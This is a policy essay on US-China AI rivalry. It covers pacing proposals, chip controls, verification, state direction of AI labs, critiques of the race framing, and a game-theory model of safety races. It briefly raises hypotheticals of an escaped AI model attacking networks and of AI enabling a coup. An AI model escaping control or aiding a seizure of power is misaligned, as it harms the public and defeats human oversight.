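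The global coordination part of the plan depends on Beijing's consent. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and would take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei wrote that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic estimated in May that America led by at least several months. A lead of that size would not cover even a one-year slowdown. The companies could slow down for that long only if chip controls widened the lead first, if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, or if Beijing agreed to join. Amodei was counting on chip controls. He wrote that his measures, if executed well, would slow China enough to widen the lead significantly over three to five years. But he also thought the danger might be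 6 to 12 months away, and chip controls may need longer than that to take effect.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Their support matters because companies would have to carry out the second step together, but it required little of them, since none had to slow down until the others did. Trump dismissed the idea, and Sacks told the companies they could simply slow themselves down.

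### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined legislation based on the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It proposes five principles for a law on frontier companies. The longer a principle would delay a model, the more it depends on China.

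| Principle | What American companies would do | What it assumes about China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers of their models. | Very little, because staff can do much of this during training. |
| Testing and auditing | Let outsiders test models and check safety claims. | That the lead is longer than the tests. A few weeks are affordable, but a model that fails could wait much longer. |
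| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders continuing access inside the company. | Very little, provided that secrets do not leak. |
| Speed limits on recursive self-improvement | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. | That Chinese developers are far enough behind, or slow enough, for repeated waits not to use up the lead. |
| Pacing the frontier | Keep advances in capability to a rate that safety work can match. | That China also slows, or that the lead grows to a year or more. |

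Of the measures that can be quantified, the speed limit would reduce the American lead the most. A company that reached a much stronger model twice a year would wait a total of four to six months annually. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. If China kept its pace and nothing else changed, that lead would last between one and a little over two years. A company could still sell the new model and use its older ones for research while it waited, which would reduce the loss. But the loss could be larger than this estimate if the strongest models have become the main source of progress, which is what worries Amodei.

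### Can Washington hold China back?

The obvious objection is that the plan would help China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers this for the milder rules, guessing that outside safety audits and location checks on chips would cost "maybe another 1%". That may well be right about audits, but supporters of a mandatory wait between models need evidence that China can be slowed.

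Supporters' best evidence comes from Chinese executives. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. Liang has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". The executives had little reason to flatter American policy, although a chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for being behind.

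Forecasts also put the United States ahead in computing power. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also includes an estimate that America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its rules.

China's models have nevertheless stayed close to the lead, with Moonshot releasing Kimi K3 nearly four years after the Biden administration first restricted chip exports. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers have made up the difference by cheating. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that they used distillation to "freeload" on American investment and offset their lack of compute. But if smuggling and distillation have kept China within months of the lead, Washington has yet to show that it can hold China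 back. Under the plan, officials would have to enforce the controls much better than they have so far, and do so before American companies slowed down much.

The heavy use of distillation also gives supporters another argument. If Chinese companies improve their models largely by copying American ones, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to support starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. The group had earlier published a scenario in which an international agreement came first. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since only one country can produce a frontier model and the need for a global deal rests on the fear that China would overtake the United States.

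Slowing American companies also slows Chinese developers for as long as those developers depend on following American work. If they can advance on their own, an American slowdown gives them a chance to take the lead. Chinese companies have capable researchers who publish innovations of their own, so copying probably explains some but not all of their progress. A short American slowdown might therefore shrink the lead by less than the length of the slowdown. Over a year or two, however, developers who had relied on American models would have time and reason to learn to do without them.

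### Would Beijing match American restraint?

China's government answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press report by Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. He also said all parties should work together on AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector.

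The commerce ministry had used harsher language on 9 September, three days before the essay, when it answered the American security agencies' accusations of distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Stan presented very similar words as the ministry's reply to Amodei, but they appear to come from this earlier statement. The ministry also said it was willing to hold constructive talks with the United States on AI risks.

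China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same month.

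Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. A hotline could still prevent a disaster if, say, an escaped model attacked Chinese networks and Beijing mistook the attack for a deliberate American operation. But it does not limit what either country builds. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote in November, and it is the only part of his third step that the governments have put in writing.

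Trump's position is at least as much of an obstacle to a mutual slowdown as anything Beijing has said, contrary to the usual view of who would obstruct an agreement. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's minister of state security has also called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Such statements are easy to make, and a Chinese official who wants AI under control may mean the control of the Communist Party, but they give American negotiators something to test.

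### How either side could check

An agreement to slow down would be worth little if each government suspected the other of training models in secret. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* compares the problem with nuclear arms control, in which inspection technology let hostile governments make deals without trusting each other. IFP recommends that Washington use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines with China on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

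*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed proposal that shows how much this might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in a training run, and inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they were used. The agreement would also restrict dangerous research while preserving access to today's safe applications. It aims to halt dangerous advances, which goes well beyond Amodei's pacing, but just slowing development would require much the same inspections.

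Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because they are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and large training runs need thousands of them in one place. Smuggling and the use of rented foreign data centres already make counting harder. Export controls may make it harder still in the long run, because they push China towards domestic chips, whose makers have no obligation to report to American inspectors. If China's AI industry ran mostly on Nvidia hardware, it would be more dangerous in a race but easier to monitor under a treaty.

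### Cooperation from a country under embargo

Chinese commentators have focused on the tension between restricting China and asking for its help. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei admits global pacing requires cooperation with China, yet advocates restrictions meant to widen the American lead. Global Times represents Beijing's interests, but independent analysts see the same difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo and Chan that, from Beijing's perspective, an obvious question was what safety cooperation would look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute.

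Anthropic answers that engagement works best from strength. In its May paper, it wrote that a large American lead would make productive talks more likely, since the United States would have more to offer and Beijing less hope of winning. Governments do sometimes negotiate because they are losing, but they also refuse agreements that would lock in their inferiority. Chinese officials would see a speed limit on both countries as such an agreement if America were a year ahead. They might accept if Washington offered chips in return for inspections. Amodei's November version of the third step rules out that bargain, because he wants talks "while also holding the line on export controls".

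Others object to the rhetoric more than the controls. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about chips but thought that such an adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Bauschard (2026) goes further in *The Race to What?*, accepting that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finding the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks how China would react if America came close to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to get there would dominate the other permanently, they would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety or sabotage American data centres. A wide lead can therefore be dangerous too, which Anthropic's paper barely discusses.

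### Whose interests the plan serves

Anthropic has much to gain from this policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Chinese open models are challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese access to American technology to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei who now directs a robotics programme in Shenzhen, said that once people see AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

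Karpf, who writes about the public statements of technology executives, noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race as it prepared to go public, and that it had talked of a potential market of $30 trillion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the companies set the pace themselves.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. An agreement that froze every company at its present rate of progress would keep Anthropic in front. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would bind Anthropic first and give Google or Meta time to catch up. A company that cared only about market share would be unlikely to propose such a rule. The measures against distillation are the clearest case of self-interest, since they would protect Anthropic's revenue even if they did nothing for safety. Even so, the July letter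 is hard to explain as a scheme to help Anthropic, because many of its signatories worked for competitors.

Amodei's interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence on claims that rest mostly on Anthropic's word, such as how much distillation has helped China and how soon AI will automate its own development. They also strengthen the case for having someone else enforce the rules, and Amodei's proposed law would have the government do so. For now, Anthropic has admitted evaluators under a voluntary commitment that it could withdraw, and the September accord at the White House doesn't hold its competitors to anything stricter.

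## The case for putting AI companies under stronger state direction

Amodei wants the government to enforce safety rules on companies that otherwise make their own decisions. Advocates of state direction want officials to make some of those decisions, because they think AI matters too much to national power for a few private owners to control it.

Under state direction, AI companies would get money, electricity, chips or protection from spies in return for giving up some control over what they build, whom they hire and when they release models. Industrial support can provide the same help but leaves those decisions to the companies. Proposals for state direction differ widely in how much control companies would lose.

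The case for state direction is stronger if AI is more like the atomic bomb than like electricity. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that every tank and missile relies on electricity, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for it. Governments buy electricity, steel and computers from private firms and still keep their military superiority. AI would differ from these goods if a few months' lead in it could decide a war, as advocates of state direction fear.

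### The commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. All 12 members approved the report, which was published that November. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

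The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the necessary equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence ordering system. A chipmaker with a full order book would generally have to accept a DX-rated order and make its other customers wait.

For AI developers, the plan was milder than its name suggests. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo projects had with industry. A company could presumably turn down such a contract, but if it accepted, it would have to deliver what the government ordered.

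Kuiken argued that America should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is an argument for insurance, and it would justify the project whatever the evidence about Chinese progress. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, which does not explain how anyone would control it.

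### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a bigger change five months earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought literal nationalisation was possible but expected a joint venture between AI developers, cloud providers and the government, which might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge into it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his).

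A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government would keep military uses for itself. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the air force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not manage superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, on their own. He thought none of them could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. He compared a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal. He also expected competing startups to rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. Supporters of pacing want to do the same through regulation, but he thought regulators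 would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

He said that his main claim was a prediction and that he was unsure whether the project would be competent. His own historical example gives reason for doubt. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for research.

As of December 2026, the leading companies are still separate and privately owned, though the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has not ended. In March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Sam Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

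### Guarding the laboratories

A government could leave the companies independent and still require them to guard their models. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all of America's frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, addressed the problem in testimony to the House's China committee in April 2026.

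*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites one proven case. In January a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets after he took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology. Mahmood also says insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the trained parameters of leading models, which would be far more serious because a thief could run the model immediately. But his source for the insiders' belief is Gladstone's report, so it adds no independent evidence.

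Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop AI security standards, but it set no deadline and covered only companies that sell to the Pentagon. Mahmood suggested that Congress require standards within months and let the Pentagon impose them on every American frontier lab, so that a company could not avoid them by giving up defence work. He also proposed that companies report attempted breaches by foreign states, that employees who expose security failures be protected, and that the National Security Agency stage mock attacks on companies that agree to them.

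Security requirements can also drive away staff. Mahmood noted that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He cited the figure to show the espionage risk, but it is also a rough measure of how much talent American companies could lose through strict vetting.

### Experts inside government

Officials also need to understand the models they are supposed to oversee. Mahmood testified that the testing office CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million in total since 2023, about an eleventh of the funding for its British counterpart. Two government documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. He suggested giving it $50 million to $100 million a year. The higher figure is about an eighth of one per cent of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025.

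He also wanted Congress to fund the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how adversaries use technologies such as AI, and to request a formal intelligence estimate of China's progress. Lawfare described the Trump administration's changing approach in 2026 as "dominating AI by understanding it" but called the signals inconsistent.

A bigger CAISI would let officials check what companies tell them, though it would not by itself force a company to do anything. Being able to check would make the government's other powers more useful and rash use of them less likely. Mahmood did not want the government to own the companies, and said that American dominance in AI "thrives under private competition".

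### A share in the companies

Government ownership of stakes in AI companies has become a real possibility, though mostly for domestic reasons. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump said in June the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case days earlier, and many of Trump's own voters were uneasy about AI. Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds, which invest on the public's behalf, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

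A 5% stake would give the government income but little control unless the shares came with special rights, because a 5% shareholder cannot outvote the others. The stake could even make the government more reluctant to restrain the companies, since a government that owns part of a company it regulates loses money when a rule lowers the company's profits. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

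Some people want full nationalisation for reasons that have little to do with China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman objected to leaving such a dangerous technology with "oligarchs".

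### Where partnership ends

Trump has compared a much looser arrangement to the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order he signed that November, says America is in a race for technological dominance and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is meant to use AI for science and, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), to double the productivity of American research.

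Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. Within 270 days, the secretary also had to try to demonstrate a platform combining federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on at least one of those challenges.

Companies can take part through cooperative research agreements. The secretary has to set clear policies on who owns the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets. To get access, companies must let officials vet their users and follow federal cybersecurity rules. A company that dislikes these terms can stay out and keep training its own models.

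The state is directing a company when the company cannot refuse, or would lose something it needs by refusing. The DX rating fits that definition, and Pentagon security standards for every lab would too. The GAIN AI Act would also fit, because it would give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. It had not become law by late June, according to *JUST IN* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office.

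*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in 2026, uses "soft nationalization" to mean government control without ownership. This would probably begin with reporting and testing. Officials would then get a say in risky releases, and later companies would develop classified models and give the government priority in a crisis. A full takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A voluntary arrangement can become a step in this process. Several AI executives reportedly believe officials already expect early access to their models, although the June order calls such access voluntary.

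The government could also take control of AI development without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains that a state project could monopolise the necessary computing power, which would amount to a ban on training frontier models anywhere else.

### Would America be copying China?

Critics object that with stronger state direction, America would be adopting the system it is competing against. Kuiken's examples of the Manhattan and Apollo projects are a fair reply, since both were American and relied on private contractors.

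China also gives its AI companies more freedom than the objection implies. The Cairo Review describes its approach as "state steering", in which officials influence private companies through computing power, government purchases, technical standards and model registration. Beijing has reason not to seize the companies, because a takeover could drive out engineers and slow research. Aschenbrenner's merged project, with its researchers under guard, would involve more state control than China's approach.

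Mahmood thinks China may still centralise its AI industry because it is behind. He cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Pooling this supply could help China compete. American companies have enough computing power to train several frontier models at once, so they have less to gain from pooling it.

### One project or several

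American AI advanced while several companies competed to build the best model, and a single programme would end most of that competition. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that the United States would lose the race if it nationalised AI, because its government has limited organisational capacity. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* points to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people never fully write down. The government could seize a company's computers and still fail to train the next model if the researchers resigned.

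A state programme can still keep some competition. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* proposes a partnership like the one that produced Covid vaccines within a year. In that programme, the government backed several manufacturers using different methods. It could likewise set the goal for AI developers and pay for their work without merging them. But keeping more competition would mean less of the security and unified control that Aschenbrenner wanted, because the government would have several laboratories to protect from spies and developers would still feel pressure to beat each other.

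### Power in fewer hands

Swanson calls a centralised partnership between government and the big AI companies "the ultimate threat". He fears a repeat of the social media era, when he says dominant companies worked with the government to censor people. A state that controlled the only frontier models would also have little reason to let outsiders examine its mistakes.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. He argues that elected governments already command armies, and that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained those governments for centuries. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he proposes that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project.

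His own warning about chief executives weakens this reply. He thinks one of them might be able to overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have automated most of their jobs. A president with the same systems would need fewer soldiers and officials, so fewer people could refuse an order, and Senate confirmation would do little to change that.

### Provoking the rival

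*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national AI project could make other countries fear for their security and sovereignty, and instead favors a partnership between companies and several allied democracies under American leadership. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override its security demands, while American analysts often regard Chinese companies as effectively state-run.

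Aschenbrenner would offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on military uses. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which America shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

Smaller countries might accept, since few of them could build superintelligence anyway. But China would have to give up a programme that is only months behind and trust an American promise it could not enforce. If Chinese leaders believed the American project would succeed, they would have a strong reason to pool their companies' chips and researchers. The American project could then cause the centralised Chinese effort that Mahmood fears.

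## The case that the race is a bad guide to domestic policy

Supporters of deregulation, pacing and state direction all base their views on how Washington should treat American AI companies on the rivalry with China. Critics of the race framing think officials should judge an AI rule as governments judge rules for medicines or cars, by weighing the harm it prevents against its drawbacks. Any advantage the rule gave Chinese companies would count as a drawback, and would need evidence like the others.

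Critics give three reasons for not letting the race guide domestic policy. The first is that "race" is the wrong word for what the two countries are doing. The second is that companies bring up China to get policies they would want anyway. The third, held by some critics, is that racing is itself the main danger. The first and third are in tension, because racing is most dangerous when the winner gets a decisive prize, and people who object to the word "race" usually deny that there is one.

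### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the White House's comparison of AI with the space race. The space race had an obvious end, when Americans put a flag on the Moon, whereas a country that falls behind in AI can keep working and catch up. They think that a military lead would last only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and that officials who want this should say so openly.

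They also argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. An American company that speeds up may therefore help its Chinese rivals do the same. The professors acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

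Arbel and Tokson's case is weakest on recursive self-improvement. If AI can build better AI, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. In May, they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. By September, Amodei thought recursive self-improvement had begun. Chinese models stayed close that summer, so the leader has not clearly pulled away, but self-improvement could still make the competition resemble a race.

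China's plans also fit the race metaphor badly, since they put wide use of AI ahead of AGI, as Chan told Congress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI races instead of one, because AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon.

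But a country can get AGI without its government planning for it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and OpenAI set the same goal without a government plan. Evidence about Beijing's intentions is reassuring about the Chinese state, but it is less useful for predicting what Chinese companies may produce.

Bauschard asks what Amodei means by a Chinese lead. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, for example if China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or recover from. He would also ask whether the advantage works outside a benchmark and will survive the next model release. These questions help identify which domestic rules could affect national security. A month's delay to a consumer chatbot would hardly affect it, but a rule that kept the best models from the people defending power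 grids might.

### An argument that suits every company

Facebook had prepared the competition argument before most Americans had heard of OpenAI. On 10 April 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had harvested information from 87 million users. The Associated Press photographed his notes. If senators asked about breaking up the company, he planned to say that American tech companies were a "key asset for America" and that "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* called the reference to China "somewhat unexpected" at a hearing about data protection.

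Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

One test of an argument that cites Chinese competition is whether the company making it would want the same policy without a Chinese rival. Facebook would have fought a break-up even if China had no internet companies, and OpenAI surely would still have wanted permission to train on copyrighted works. Anthropic's request for tighter chip controls is different because it makes little sense without China, though the controls may also be good for Anthropic's business.

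Transformer gives several later examples. In 2017, Sam Altman warned officials from American intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later decided the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

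Khawam, the former State Department lawyer who said the race narrative was "used to unlock" unrelated policies, made a milder criticism when he told Roll Call that the framing was "incomplete". It conveys the urgency of competing for compute, talent and military uses, but it leaves out much of what AI policy must address. For example, a federal override of state consumer protection laws raises questions about the rights of states and consumers, and the answers don't depend on who is ahead.

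The same suspicion can apply to companies that ask for rules. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He rejects comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervision works only when the government requires it and can impose large fines. He adds that evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people paid far more, and that many would eventually apply for jobs there. He agrees with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that the commission could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively.

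Some critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's approach to China.

A self-interested argument can still be true. Breaking up Facebook might have helped Chinese companies. The history is a good reason to ask companies for evidence that a rule would help China, and by how much, but officials can't infer the answer from it.

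### How a race raises the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how competitors who all fear a disaster can still make one likely. It works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
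3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.
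6. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In one example, two teams each have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. The extra risk matters only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the cut is worthwhile. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The gain and loss from a further cut balance when safety reaches 50%, at which point the chance of disaster is also 50%.

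With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it gives the extra risk less weight and cuts safety to 20%.

Knowledge can make things worse. If both teams know each other's capability, the stronger one always wins, but at an enmity of 1 it can afford only as much safety as it has lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 30%, because with more precautions it would tempt the weaker team to cut corners and overtake it. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. The formulas give these results for a maximum capability of 1:

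| Teams and enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Adding teams to a race can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. This is because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

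Supporters of the other positions can use the model too. Anthropic's argument that a bigger lead allows more safety matches the model's case in which teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging groups to merge, as Aschenbrenner wants. The most useful result for critics of the race is the effect of enmity, because politicians can raise or lower enmity by how they treat a rival.

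The same assumptions can be used to work out the effect of a law that binds only one team, a case the paper does not consider. If one of the two uninformed teams must take complete precautions and the other knows this, the other has less need to cut corners, and its best choice is a safety level of about 82%. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The regulated team wins a third of the time instead of half, but its AI always works when it wins, so its chance of building a working AI rises from 25% to 33%.

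Supporters of the competition argument would point out that the rival's chance of building a working AI more than doubles, from 25% to 54%. But at an enmity of 1, the regulated team is still better off. The law would leave it worse off only if a Chinese success were worse than a disaster. The investor Marc Andreessen comes close to that view. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

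These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one prize, one moment of danger, and two teams that start with equal chances. A Chinese developer that did not believe in the danger would not become more careful when its American rival slowed down. Still, the example shows that a one-sided safety rule can reduce the total risk even when it makes the rival more likely to win.

The atomic bomb is a less clear-cut example. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) reports that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but physicists still worried about a catastrophe when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. America had pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

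Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as some people think, a country about to lose the race would have strong reasons to start a war first. They also argue that racing would make countries more likely to lose control of their systems and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Better verification could solve that problem.

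By their argument, racing is extremely dangerous if the prize is decisive, and there is less reason to race if it is not. Supporters of racing can reply that AI is valuable enough to compete over but not to start a war over, and many officials probably believe something like this. That view is reasonable, but it justifies ordinary industrial policy better than it justifies accepting unusual risks. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, arguing that the danger of moving too slowly with military AI outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

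### When talk starts the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both an AI race and talk of one. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody were racing, by making officials treat caution as a defeat and cooperation as naive. They proposed looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

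Arbel and Tokson explain how talk of an AI race could start one. One government invests faster because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees the investment as a threat and responds, and each then has proof that it was right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

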